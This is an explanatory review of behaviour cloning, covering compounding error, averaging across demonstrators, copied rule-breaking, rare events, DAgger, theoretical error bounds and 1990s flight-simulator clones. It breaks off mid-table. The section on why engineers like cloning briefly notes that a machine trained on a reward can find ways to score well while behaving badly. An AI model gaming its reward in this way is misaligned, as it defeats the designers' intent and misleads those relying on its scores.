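# Learning from noisy human demonstrations in safety-critical settings: where behaviour cloning fails and how constraints help

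## What it means to learn by copying people

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying recordings of someone doing it. A learning program goes through the recordings moment by moment, predicts what the person did, and adjusts itself until its predictions match. Engineers have used the method to fly simulated aircraft, move robot arms and steer cars. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of techniques that learn from demonstrations. The people being copied make mistakes, break rules out of habit, and seldom get into danger while anyone is recording, so a machine can match the recordings closely and still crash.

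### A car in its lane

For a car that has to stay in its lane, the state is its situation at a given moment, including its distance from the lane markings, its heading and speed, the bend ahead, the grip of the road, and the cyclist behind the parked van. An observation is the part of the state that the machine receives through its cameras and other sensors. An action is what the driver does in response, here a steering angle with some amount of throttle or brake. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A demonstration is a recording of a demonstrator doing the task, stored as a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. The demonstrator is usually a person but can also be a program.

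*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small system of this kind, built in a driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the policy receives camera images, laser-scanner readings, the car's speed and acceleration, and the path of the lane ahead. It returns throttle, brake and steering commands. The training data was about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's own autopilot program. Each input covers the last five frames, a quarter of a second, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) recommends this kind of short memory wherever a machine sees only part of its situation.

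### The objective

Write $s$ for what the policy receives, $a$ for an action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to that action. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network. Given $M$ recorded pairs of situation and action, behaviour cloning looks for

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

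In words: choose the policy that gives the highest average log-probability to what the demonstrator actually did.

The logarithm is there for convenience. Santana starts from the probability that the policy would have produced all the recorded actions, which is a product of many small numbers if each pair is independent of the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which policy maximises it. The pairs aren't really independent, since two frames a twentieth of a second apart are almost the same, but assuming they are makes the calculation manageable.

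Suppose the recordings contain ten near-identical approaches to one bend, and the driver steered left in eight of them and went straight on in two. Under the formula, a policy that gives "left" a probability of 0.5 scores an average of −0.69, while one that gives it 0.8 scores −0.50, the highest possible. If the driver went straight on through lapses of attention, the best possible clone, choosing actions with the probabilities it has learned, will still go straight on one time in five.

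Steering angles vary continuously, so engineers often assume a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted angle. The log-probability is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so the task becomes ordinary least squares, and the best prediction is the average of the recorded angles. The average is usually sensible, but if half the drivers pass a fallen box on the left and half on the right, steering by the average sends the car into the box.

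*Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, reaches the same objective in a different way. The goal is to find the policy that differs least from the demonstrator's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions) averaged over the situations in the recordings. Because that average includes only situations the demonstrator encountered, the clone has no training objective in any others.

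### Why engineers like it

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, choosing a measure of error, and minimising that error. Nobody has to write down a reward, a numerical score for good behaviour. Good rewards are hard to design, and a machine can find ways to score well while behaving badly. The procedure also needs no simulator, since the recordings already exist, and the machine does not have to hit kerbs to learn about them.

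Gammelli and colleagues also note that learning by trial and error may work better than copying when a good, cheap simulator is available, and that copying works poorly when the demonstrator is poor or inconsistent. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, points out that demonstrations convey the aims of the task only implicitly. The formula above, for example, has no term for lanes or collisions. Supervised fine-tuning of language models applies the same procedure to text, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds the same limit there, in that the model copies the expert's path without learning why that path was good.

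### Three defects in demonstrations

The first defect is random error in the action. A driver who means to hold the wheel at five degrees holds it at six, then at four and a half. Santana notes that demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate, and move jerkily when the controls are coarse. If such errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging removes most of them. With a typical error of two degrees, the mean of a hundred passes through the same bend is off by about 0.2 degrees. Human errors seldom meet these conditions. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes human demonstrations as having several distinct patterns and irregular noise. In its simulated lunar lander test, the comparison imitation methods appeared unable to learn from human demonstrations.

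Systematic errors, including habitual rule-breaking, do not average out. If everyone drives at 36 on a road with a limit of 30, more recordings only give a more precise estimate of 36. The same problem arises when the demonstrator is a program. The autopilot in Kieto's simulator ignored traffic lights and signs during recording, so the clone could not learn from the data to stop at either. Removing bad demonstrations can help. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work, RoboMimic, in which removing the worst demonstrations from a set recorded by several people markedly improved the resulting policy. But this requires a way to tell good demonstrations from bad, and it fails when all the demonstrators share the same habit.

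Demonstrations can also be incomplete. Some situations may be missing or rare. Kieto's recordings contain no other traffic or pedestrians, and although the collection procedure balanced left turns, right turns and straight runs, 89% of the training examples show the car going straight, because even a drive with a turn consists mostly of approaching and leaving the junction. A recording may also lack information that the demonstrator had. For example, a driver may pull over because of a siren that a camera without a microphone doesn't record. In Kieto's simulator, the lane path supplied to the policy always followed the first branch on the map at a junction, whichever way the autopilot then turned, so training longer on this data cannot recover the autopilot's choice of route.

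### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a policy's predicted actions with recorded ones, without carrying the predictions out. The tester shows the policy a frame from a recording, measures the difference between its steering angle and the driver's, and moves on to the next recorded frame. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says these tests are cheap and repeatable but cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, so each action affects what it observes next. A one-degree steering error now also shifts the car, which makes the next frame slightly less like the training data and can lead to further errors. This is called compounding error, and the next section works through a numerical example.

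Kieto's clone had an average steering error of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, measured on held-back parts of the recordings it had trained on. Kieto does not treat this as proof that the clone can drive. In closed loop, with no other traffic, it drove for hours without a collision. However, Kieto watched these runs rather than logging them on a fixed set of routes, so they support little beyond a claim about empty simulated roads.

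The two kinds of test sometimes agree. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The overall NAVSIM scores ranked the systems in much the same order as the Bench2Drive scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), although some systems changed places. For the part of the NAVSIM score that counts collisions, the correlation was only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems. Some of that gap arises because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, so timid systems lose points.

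Closed-loop results also need care because they depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a chosen path into wheel movements. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, makes this point and recommends reporting at least one open-loop and one closed-loop test. Open-loop scores often penalise good policies for choosing a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, because the recorded driver did something else.

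### Why safety-critical tasks need a different standard

A task is safety-critical when a failure can injure or kill someone. A few rare failures then cause most of the harm, but they barely affect an average taken over ordinary moments. In Kieto's data the autopilot was braking in 2% of the examples, so a policy that never braked would be right about whether to brake 98% of the time. A policy that makes twenty decisions a second and gets 99.9% of them right still makes a mistake every fifty seconds on average. Most of those mistakes will be harmless, but the percentage doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

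Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimates in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Three thousand hours of recorded driving at 30 miles an hour would cover 90,000 miles and most likely contain no fatal crash.

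*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses how the rarity of critical events affects training. A network learns by estimating, from a sample of data, which way to adjust its parameters. The paper assumes that ordinary moments contribute nothing to this estimate on average, and makes a further simplifying assumption about the size of the adjustments. If critical events occur once in $10^{r}$ records, the estimate from all the data then has at least $10^{r}$ times the variance of one that counts only the critical records, or at least a million times for events that occur once in a million records. Liu and Feng acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised, but some increase in variance is hard to avoid, and it gets worse when demonstrators drive more safely, because their recordings then contain less information about danger.

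### Constraints, planning and reinforcement learning

Most of the remedies in later sections add something that the demonstrations lack. One such addition is a constraint, a condition that behaviour must satisfy, such as keeping all four wheels inside the lane. A hard constraint may never be broken. A soft constraint is a penalty on violations. The policy maximises its performance minus $\lambda$ times the amount of violation, so it will sometimes violate the constraint if $\lambda$ is low enough. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a third kind between the two, a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, but they require an accurate model of the machine and tend to make it over-cautious.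 They can also be impossible to satisfy, because when chance plays a part, the probability of a violation usually can't be reduced to zero, according to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022). The 2025 review recommends soft penalties during training and a hard check when the machine acts.

Planning means choosing an action by working out its consequences. A search-based planner for the car in its lane might generate thirty possible paths for the next few seconds, predict where the car and its neighbours would be on each, discard the paths that break a hard constraint, and take the best of the rest. A plain clone skips these steps and maps each observation directly to an action. The planner needs a model that predicts well and a written definition of "best", and bad predictions lead it to bad choices.

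Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act and rewarding or penalising the results. The simplest form of the update, set out by Gammelli and colleagues, closely resembles behaviour cloning. Cloning raises the log-probability of every demonstrated action equally, whereas reinforcement learning raises the log-probability of the policy's own actions in proportion to the reward that followed. The policy therefore gets practice in the situations that its own mistakes create, which a cloned policy does not. However, someone has to write the reward, and the policy has to make mistakes as it learns, preferably in a simulator.

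### The cases that follow

A worked example comes first, a noisy driver in a single lane, to show how fast small errors grow and which defects extra data can cure. Eight cases then each take up one question:

- Flight simulators in the 1990s: why did clones that could fly a whole route fail after small changes?
- Robots taught by ordinary people: can a learner separate what people meant from what they did?
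- Waymo's 100,000 miles of city driving: how much does a collision penalty add to copying?
- The nuPlan driving benchmark: do written rules and search drive better than learned copies?
- Traffic signs: why did driving policies not pick up rules that apply on every journey?
- Simulated obstacle courses: can a program infer a constraint that nobody wrote down?
- Two racing cars: is it better to teach limits through a person's interventions or to build them into training?
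- Robot arms and robotaxis: what does a last check before each action prevent, and what does it cost?

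## A worked example: copying a noisy driver in one lane

A driver keeps to one lane for a minute while a recorder stores the situation and the driver's action ten times a second, which gives 600 steps. An engineer trains a clone on many such recordings and lets it drive the same road. The numbers are invented and small enough to check by hand. The example shows five ways a clone can go wrong, and more recordings of the same kind reliably fix only one.

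### Small errors that compound

Suppose the clone picks a wrong action once in 10,000 steps, an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Suppose too that one wrong action takes the car off course and that it never gets back, because no recording shows a driver returning from there. The car is off course at step $t$ if it has gone wrong at least once by then, which has a probability of $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, or roughly $t\epsilon$. Adding these probabilities over a run of $T = 600$ steps gives the expected number of steps off course:

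$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} = \frac{0.0001 \times 600 \times 601}{2} \approx 18.$$

About 94% of runs contain no mistake. In the other 6%, the car goes wrong halfway through on average and spends about 300 steps off course. If the drive lasts two minutes instead of one, the expected number of steps off course across all runs rises from 18 to about 69, almost four times as many.

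A cruder count gives a general bound. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $T\epsilon = 0.06$, and a mistake can add at most 600 steps to the cost, so the expected cost is at most $T^2\epsilon = 36$. This is double the earlier figure because it treats every mistake as if it affected the whole run. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves the bound for any task in which the cost of a single step is between 0 and 1. The cost can actually grow quadratically, as shown by an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). With the lane's numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 17 mistakes.

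If the car can instead get back on course within ten steps of any mistake, each mistake adds at most ten steps off course. The expected number of mistakes is still at most 0.06, so the expected total falls to at most 0.6 steps. Doubling the length of the drive now only doubles this bound. Ross and colleagues prove the general version, $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. But $\epsilon$ here has to be the error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches. The figure of 0.6 therefore assumes that the clone stays 99.99% accurate while it is off course, which plain cloning gives no reason to expect.

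Kieto's clone made twenty decisions a second, so an hour of driving took 72,000 steps. If a car made one unrecoverable mistake per 10,000 steps on average, it would have a 0.07% chance of getting through the hour. Kieto's clone drove for hours without a collision, so its unrecoverable mistakes must be far rarer than that, either because it makes few mistakes or because it recovers from them. Kieto saw it leave the lane and steer back, but did not count how often it recovered.

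### Two ways round an obstacle

Halfway along the lane stands an obstacle. Of the recorded drivers, 80% pass 1 m to the left of its centre and 20% pass 1 m to the right. Write $x$ for the clone's sideways position, with left negative, and treat the car as a point. A clone trained on squared error minimises

$$0.8\,(x+1)^2 + 0.2\,(x-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = -0.6$. The obstacle extends 0.7 m to either side of its centre, so the clone hits it, although none of the drivers did.

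An open-loop test would not reveal the problem. The expected squared error is 0.64 for the clone that crashes and 0.80 for one that always passes on the left with the majority, so the test ranks the crashing clone higher. Training on absolute error would help here because it picks the median, which is the left-hand route. A more general remedy is a policy that can give high probability to both routes and then choose one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes this as the common rationale for diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. The policy also has to stick to its choice. If it draws a new route every tenth of a second, it can start left and then swerve right.

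### Habit against rule

The lane has a limit of 50 km/h. The recorded speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 54 km/h and a standard deviation of 4 km/h. The limit is one standard deviation below the average, so about 16% of the drivers comply. A clone that copies the average drives at 54 km/h and always breaks the limit, and more recordings only bring it closer to that speed. A clone that copies the whole spread of speeds breaks the limit about 84% of the time.

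An engineer could train only on the compliant drivers, who average about 48 km/h, but this would discard the other 84% of the data. Sorting the drivers also requires knowing the limit, and an engineer who knows it can impose it directly. The engineer cannot infer the limit from the speeds alone, because most drivers could be breaking a limit of 50 km/h, or 93% of them could be keeping to a limit of 60 km/h. Santana notes that even perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations can perform badly, because the copy reproduces what people did and not what they intended. Some methods model human error explicitly to separate actions from intentions, but they require an assumption about what the errors look like.

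### Rules that seldom matter

One step in 1,000 requires an action outside ordinary lane keeping, such as giving way to a bus pulling out. A clone that gets only these steps wrong is 99.9% accurate. At 10 steps per second, it fails 36 times an hour if each of these steps is a separate encounter.

More recordings help with this. An hour of driving contains 36 examples of giving way, so a thousand examples take about 28 hours to collect. If the rule mattered only once in a million steps, collecting a thousand examples would take about 28,000 hours. An engineer can reduce the hours needed by seeking out the rare situations or giving them more weight in training, but only if somebody has identified them.

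Kieto's training log may show a case of this. Between the end of the first pass through the data and the end of the tenth, the overall error on held-back examples fell to about an eighth of its earlier value, while the average braking error rose from 0.009 to 0.017. Braking is so rare in the data that its error could rise while the overall error fell. However, the 0.009 figure comes from a single evaluation, so part of the rise may be chance.

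### Information missing from the recordings

The lane ends at a junction with a traffic light just outside the camera's view. Two recordings contain identical frames, but the driver correctly went on in one because the light was green and correctly stopped in the other because it was red. If the light is green in 70% of the recordings, no policy that receives only these frames can be right more than 70% of the time, and the most accurate one drives through every red light. A million more recordings would only make the 70% estimate more precise. A clone might also learn to rely on some visible detail that happens to accompany stopping, which researchers call shortcut learning.

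The solution is to supply the missing information through another sensor, or through memory if the light was visible a few seconds earlier. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target. The demonstrator is a program that receives the position of every object. The learner relies on a camera whose view the arm partly blocks, so two layouts that need different pushes can look the same. The team gave the learner a memory of earlier views and a forecast of how the scene would develop, which a simulator computes once before the arm moves.

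The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) bounds how far a learner falls short when the expert acts on something the learner cannot observe. It also treats the special case in which the observation history contains all the information about the hidden quantity, which is where a memory can help. With no hidden influences, the bound reduces to Ross and Bagnell's $T^2\epsilon$.

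### What more recordings can and cannot do

| Failure | Result in the example | Effect of more recordings of the same kind | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | About 18 of 600 steps off course | Fewer mistakes, but still no examples of recovery | Recordings of recovery |
| Averaging | Collision 0.6 m left of the obstacle's centre | None | A different objective, or a policy that can represent both routes |
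| Habit against rule | 54 km/h with a limit of 50 | A more precise copy of the habit | A separately stated rule |
| Rarity | 99.9% accurate, with 36 failures an hour | A slow cure | Targeted collection or extra weight |
| Missing information | Wrong 30% of the time at the junction | None | Another sensor, or memory |

The coverage of the recordings can matter more than their number. In Kieto's project in the CARLA driving simulator, an early policy trained on roughly seven minutes of manual driving followed the road but collided in about one run in ten. The final policy, trained on the 3.3 hours of systematically collected autopilot driving, had no collisions in Kieto's runs. This is weak evidence that coverage made the difference, because the demonstrator, the amount of data and the collection method all changed together. Kieto also reports the early figures from memory, and no surviving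 data supports them. Kieto proposes settling the question by training on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the same material, but has not run this test.

Kieto measured how prediction error varies with coverage. Left turns make up 5.9% of the training examples and right turns 4.7%. Late in training, the error on held-back examples was about 2.6 times as high for left turns as for straight driving, and about twice as high for right turns. Turns may be harder to predict regardless of coverage, so thin coverage may not explain the whole gap. Data preparation also removed examples in which no single direction accounted for at least 60% of the frames, including some that showed the car beginning to turn.

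Boyalakuntla and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two learners for their robot arm on 511 simulated test scenes. The first trained only on situations that the demonstrating program had reached. The second also trained on situations it had reached itself, with the program supplying the right action for each. With 26,373 labelled situations each, the first learner succeeded in 66.7% of scenes and the second in 87.8%. With 111,555 each, the figures were 78.8% and 90.7%. Four times as much data helped the first learner, but it still succeeded less often than the second did with the smaller set.

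### DAgger: labelling the clone's own mistakes

The second learner used DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy does the task, and a recorder stores the situations it reaches, including those that follow from its mistakes.
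3. The demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in each of these situations. The answers serve only as training data, and the machine does not carry them out.
4. The engineer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4 with each new policy, and finally keeps the one that performs best in validation.

In one variant, the demonstrator takes some of the actions in step 2, and a smaller share of them each round. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach.

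Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the policies is worse than the demonstrator by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant that does not grow with $T$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the $N$ rounds produced. With $u = 10$, the part that grows with $T$ is the 0.6 steps from the lane example, but the error rate now also covers situations off course. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, which would mean thousands of rounds for the lane. The guarantee also weakens when mistakes are hard to undo. On a cliff road, where one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

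In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Plain cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, where each round was one lap of about 1,000 images, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position absent from the demonstrations, and more demonstrations did not help. The iterative methods learned to get free once their training data included that position.

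Fifteen laps at five images a second come to about 50 minutes of continuous labelling. The work is also awkward because the person has to steer a vehicle that does not respond. If control instead switches back and forth between policy and person, the machine can oscillate, which makes useful corrections difficult, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). A popular alternative, HG-DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over and hand back control. It tends to work well, but long takeovers can lead the machine away from the situations where its own policy needs help. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot that folds cardboard boxes. The team first collected ten hours of demonstrations under a strict procedure, and then 1 to 1.5 hours of interventions per DAgger round, which they call crucial for good performance. On a public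 road, a further drawback is that the policy has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them.

DAgger doesn't help when the clone fails for reasons other than compounding error. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) tested it on two animal-tracking tasks that the clone never completed correctly. The researchers collected 50 examples per task, with the model taking 90% of the actions, and accuracy stayed at 0%. They conclude that the cause was the complexity of the tasks rather than compounding error. Fifty examples are too few to rule out compounding, but the model did not place a single marker in the tests, so it failed near the start of the task.

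### Does error have to grow with the length of the task?

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that training can choose from, and $R$ the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

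$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the run does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 recorded runs guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of $R$, whether each run lasts a minute or an hour.

The result assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, and that training uses the usual log-probability objective. It also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, since otherwise the number of candidates would grow with the length of the run. The last assumption is that $R$ stays fixed as runs get longer. In the lane example, every step off course is penalised, so $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, which is still slower than quadratic growth.

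The proof works with whole runs. The log-probabilities of a run's actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so training in effect selects the policy most likely to have produced the complete runs. Foster and colleagues then bound the chance that the clone and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them drives, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The unfamiliar situations the clone reaches therefore add no extra factor to the bound.

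Ross and Bagnell's result is still correct. They keep the error rate per step fixed as the run gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recorded runs, so longer runs provide more steps to learn from. Suppose the clone has a 6% chance of making a mistake somewhere in a run, whatever the run's length, and never recovers. It then spends an average of 18 steps off course in a 600-step run and 180 in a 6,000-step run.

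The assumptions exclude much of what goes wrong in the lane. Without a view of the traffic light, no candidate policy can match the driver. If the best candidate still disagrees with the demonstrator in some fraction of steps, the bound for basic cloning multiplies that fraction by both $R$ and $T$, and this bound cannot be improved in general. Learning is also slower when demonstrators vary their actions, because the shortfall then shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Where the assumptions hold, no interactive method can beat plain cloning for every possible set of policies. Foster and colleagues add that interaction can still help in particular cases, such as a two-step task they construct in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger needs far less data on this task.

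Simchowitz and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for continuous actions such as steering angles. They consider a demonstrator who acts smoothly and without randomness, and a machine so stable that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator's control. The learner has only the recordings and does not know exactly how the machine responds to commands. Its policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same amount of randomness everywhere. They prove that in some problems of this kind, the error on the recordings can be small while the error in execution over $T$ steps is larger by a factor of at least $1.05^T$ times a constant, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. For machines that are unstable when left alone, the factor can double at every step, whatever form the policy takes.

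A special case of their construction shows why. Two cars, A and B, respond differently to steering. Once the clone has copied everything in the recordings, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by $1.5 + a$ in car A and by $-0.875 + a$ in car B, where $a$ describes how the clone reacts to the deviation. The deviation dies away only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so $a$ must be between −2.5 and −0.5 for car A and between −0.125 and 1.875 for car B. A demonstrator who knows the car chooses −1.5 for A or 0.875 for B and removes the deviation in a single step. But the recordings contain no sideways deviations, so they look the same for both cars. Whichever $a$ the clone has learned, the deviation grows by more than 18% a step in at least one car.

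The two papers are compatible because they measure copying differently. For a demonstrator without randomness, Foster and colleagues require the clone to match every action exactly throughout the run, with high probability. This is feasible when the only choices are "left" and "right", but a clone that predicts steering angles can be within a thousandth of a degree every time and never match exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in such cases the average error can shrink towards zero while the rate of exact matches stays at zero. Foster and colleagues' 2024 bound is then true but useless. Rounding all angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible again, but it would introduce small errors that can grow exponentially.

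The 2025 result shows what can happen to road vehicles in the worst case and does not predict what usually will. Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with task length in a simulated walking task, which also has continuous actions. The exponential result for stable machines assumes that the machine's response to its controls is unknown, but engineers usually know how a car responds to its steering wheel. They know much less about how other road users will react.

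Simchowitz and colleagues also tested their construction in simulation. As training went on, the clone's error on held-back recordings fell, but it performed worse in execution. Random actions did better than any learned policy because the stable system damped them out. Diffusion policies reduced the growth in error, and action chunking reduced it further. With action chunking, the policy commits to several actions (four or eight in these tests) before taking a new observation.

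Better data can work too. If the demonstrator's runs spread smoothly over the area around the usual path, and the demonstrator reliably steers back from small deviations, plain cloning's error grows only in proportion to $T$. A driver who wobbles within the lane and corrects each time can therefore be a better teacher than one who never strays. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers both remedies, chunking and deliberate exploration during the demonstrations.

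### When the demonstrator's actions are noisy

A wobble helps only if the recorded corrections are right. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who, at each step, takes the intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes one drawn at random from some distribution of errors. The learner has to do as well as the demonstrator would without these errors.

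This can be extremely hard from recordings alone, even if the learner knows how often slips occur and what they look like. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. For the lane's 600 steps, a slip rate of 0.1% multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1.8, a rate of 1% by about 420, and a rate of 10% by more than $10^{27}$. The number grows because clean runs become rare. At a slip rate of 1%, the driver completes the minute without a slip in about one run in 400. In a task where a single slip changes everything that follows, few recordings show the later part of a good run.

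If the learner can ask the same noisy demonstrator about situations it has itself reached, the number of runs needed grows at most with the square of $T$ instead of exponentially. Foster and colleagues had found no general advantage for such interaction when the target is the demonstrator's own policy. Sriraman and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, therefore identify noise as a condition under which interaction helps.

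Their experiments use language models, not vehicles. In one, a small model had to learn to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step from a teacher that had a 20% chance of making an error at each step and, after its first error, produced only random output. The model learned nothing from cloning, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. It also learned nothing from two standard interactive methods. With the new method, it reached perfect accuracy. Unlike the standard interactive methods, the new one has the model always take its most probable action while gathering situations for the teacher to label.

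If we don't know how a demonstrator errs, we may be unable to work out what they intended, however much data we have. Sriraman and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the intended action is always the same in a given situation, that slips are not too frequent, and that they are not too concentrated on one wrong action. If all slips take the same form, they must make up less than half of the actions. Typing errors usually meet these conditions. The speeding drivers in the lane do not, because 84% of them make the same kind of error.

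## Flight simulators in the 1990s: clones that flew but broke easily

Skilled operators often cannot explain how they do their job. Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes eight students who learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. They saw only four bars on a screen and did not know what the bars stood for. Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week writing programs to do the same task. None of the programs worked, although control theory provides a one-line formula that does. The students thought some of their decisions were reflexes they were unaware of.

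Researchers therefore tried to recover such skills from recordings. The computer scientist Donald Michie named the method behavioural cloning, though *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Šuc and Bratko, 1999) traces the idea to a 1964 experiment. The researchers wanted both a controller that worked and an account of the skill that people could read. They mostly used decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests and are easy to follow when small.

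### Three pilots and ninety flights

For *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log what a person did at the controls. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the procedure. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, made a long left turn back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed. The simulator made a record whenever the pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, which gave about 90,000 records. Each one contained the aircraft's position, speed, orientation and control settings.

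The team divided the route into its seven stages and trained a separate clone for each pilot, because the pilots flew differently. A pilot can hold a steady altitude, for example, by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly correcting with the elevator, which tilts the nose up or down. For each stage, a program called C4.5 built four decision trees, one each for the elevator, the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps, making 28 trees per pilot. Hand-written code detected when one stage had ended and switched to the trees for the next.

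Human reaction time complicated the training data. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden, so the stick movement is a response to an earlier situation. The team therefore paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier. When the clone flew, they delayed its commands by the same amount and averaged recent commands so that the controls moved smoothly. They had to guess the right delay, because pilots often anticipate where the aircraft will be and prepare their response.

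The resulting autopilots could fly the whole route and land. Some of their rules were very short. In one pilot's take-off rule, the clone pulls the stick back once the aircraft is moving and stops pulling when the nose passes 4 degrees. Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually keeps rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own angle.

### Clones that were steadier than their teachers

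The flight logs were full of slips and corrections that the pilots needed only because their attention had wandered. To keep the clone from copying these, the team pruned the trees, cutting off branches near the tips that mostly fitted bad data. They pruned harder and harder, flying the simulator each time, until the clone could no longer control the aircraft, and kept the smallest tree that still worked. It flew very smoothly. Michie and his co-workers had already seen a clone outperform its teacher in this way in 1990, and called it the clean-up effect. Bratko reports that the effect appeared in every task studied, but only occasionally, so engineers could not count on it.

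For *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001), one of the two researchers flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16 fighter, with varying targets for altitude, bank angle and final heading. The researchers trained a clone on half of the flights, giving it the targets as well as the instrument readings. The clone first decided whether a correction was needed and, if so, how far to move the control from its current position. Moments without a control change outnumbered moments with one by 36 to 1, so the researchers trained the first decision on equal numbers of each.

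They built one clone with C4.5 and another with a program called CART, whose trees can combine several readings in one formula. On the flights held back from training, the average deviations from the targets were:

| | Pilot | C4.5 clone | CART clone |
|---|---|---|---|
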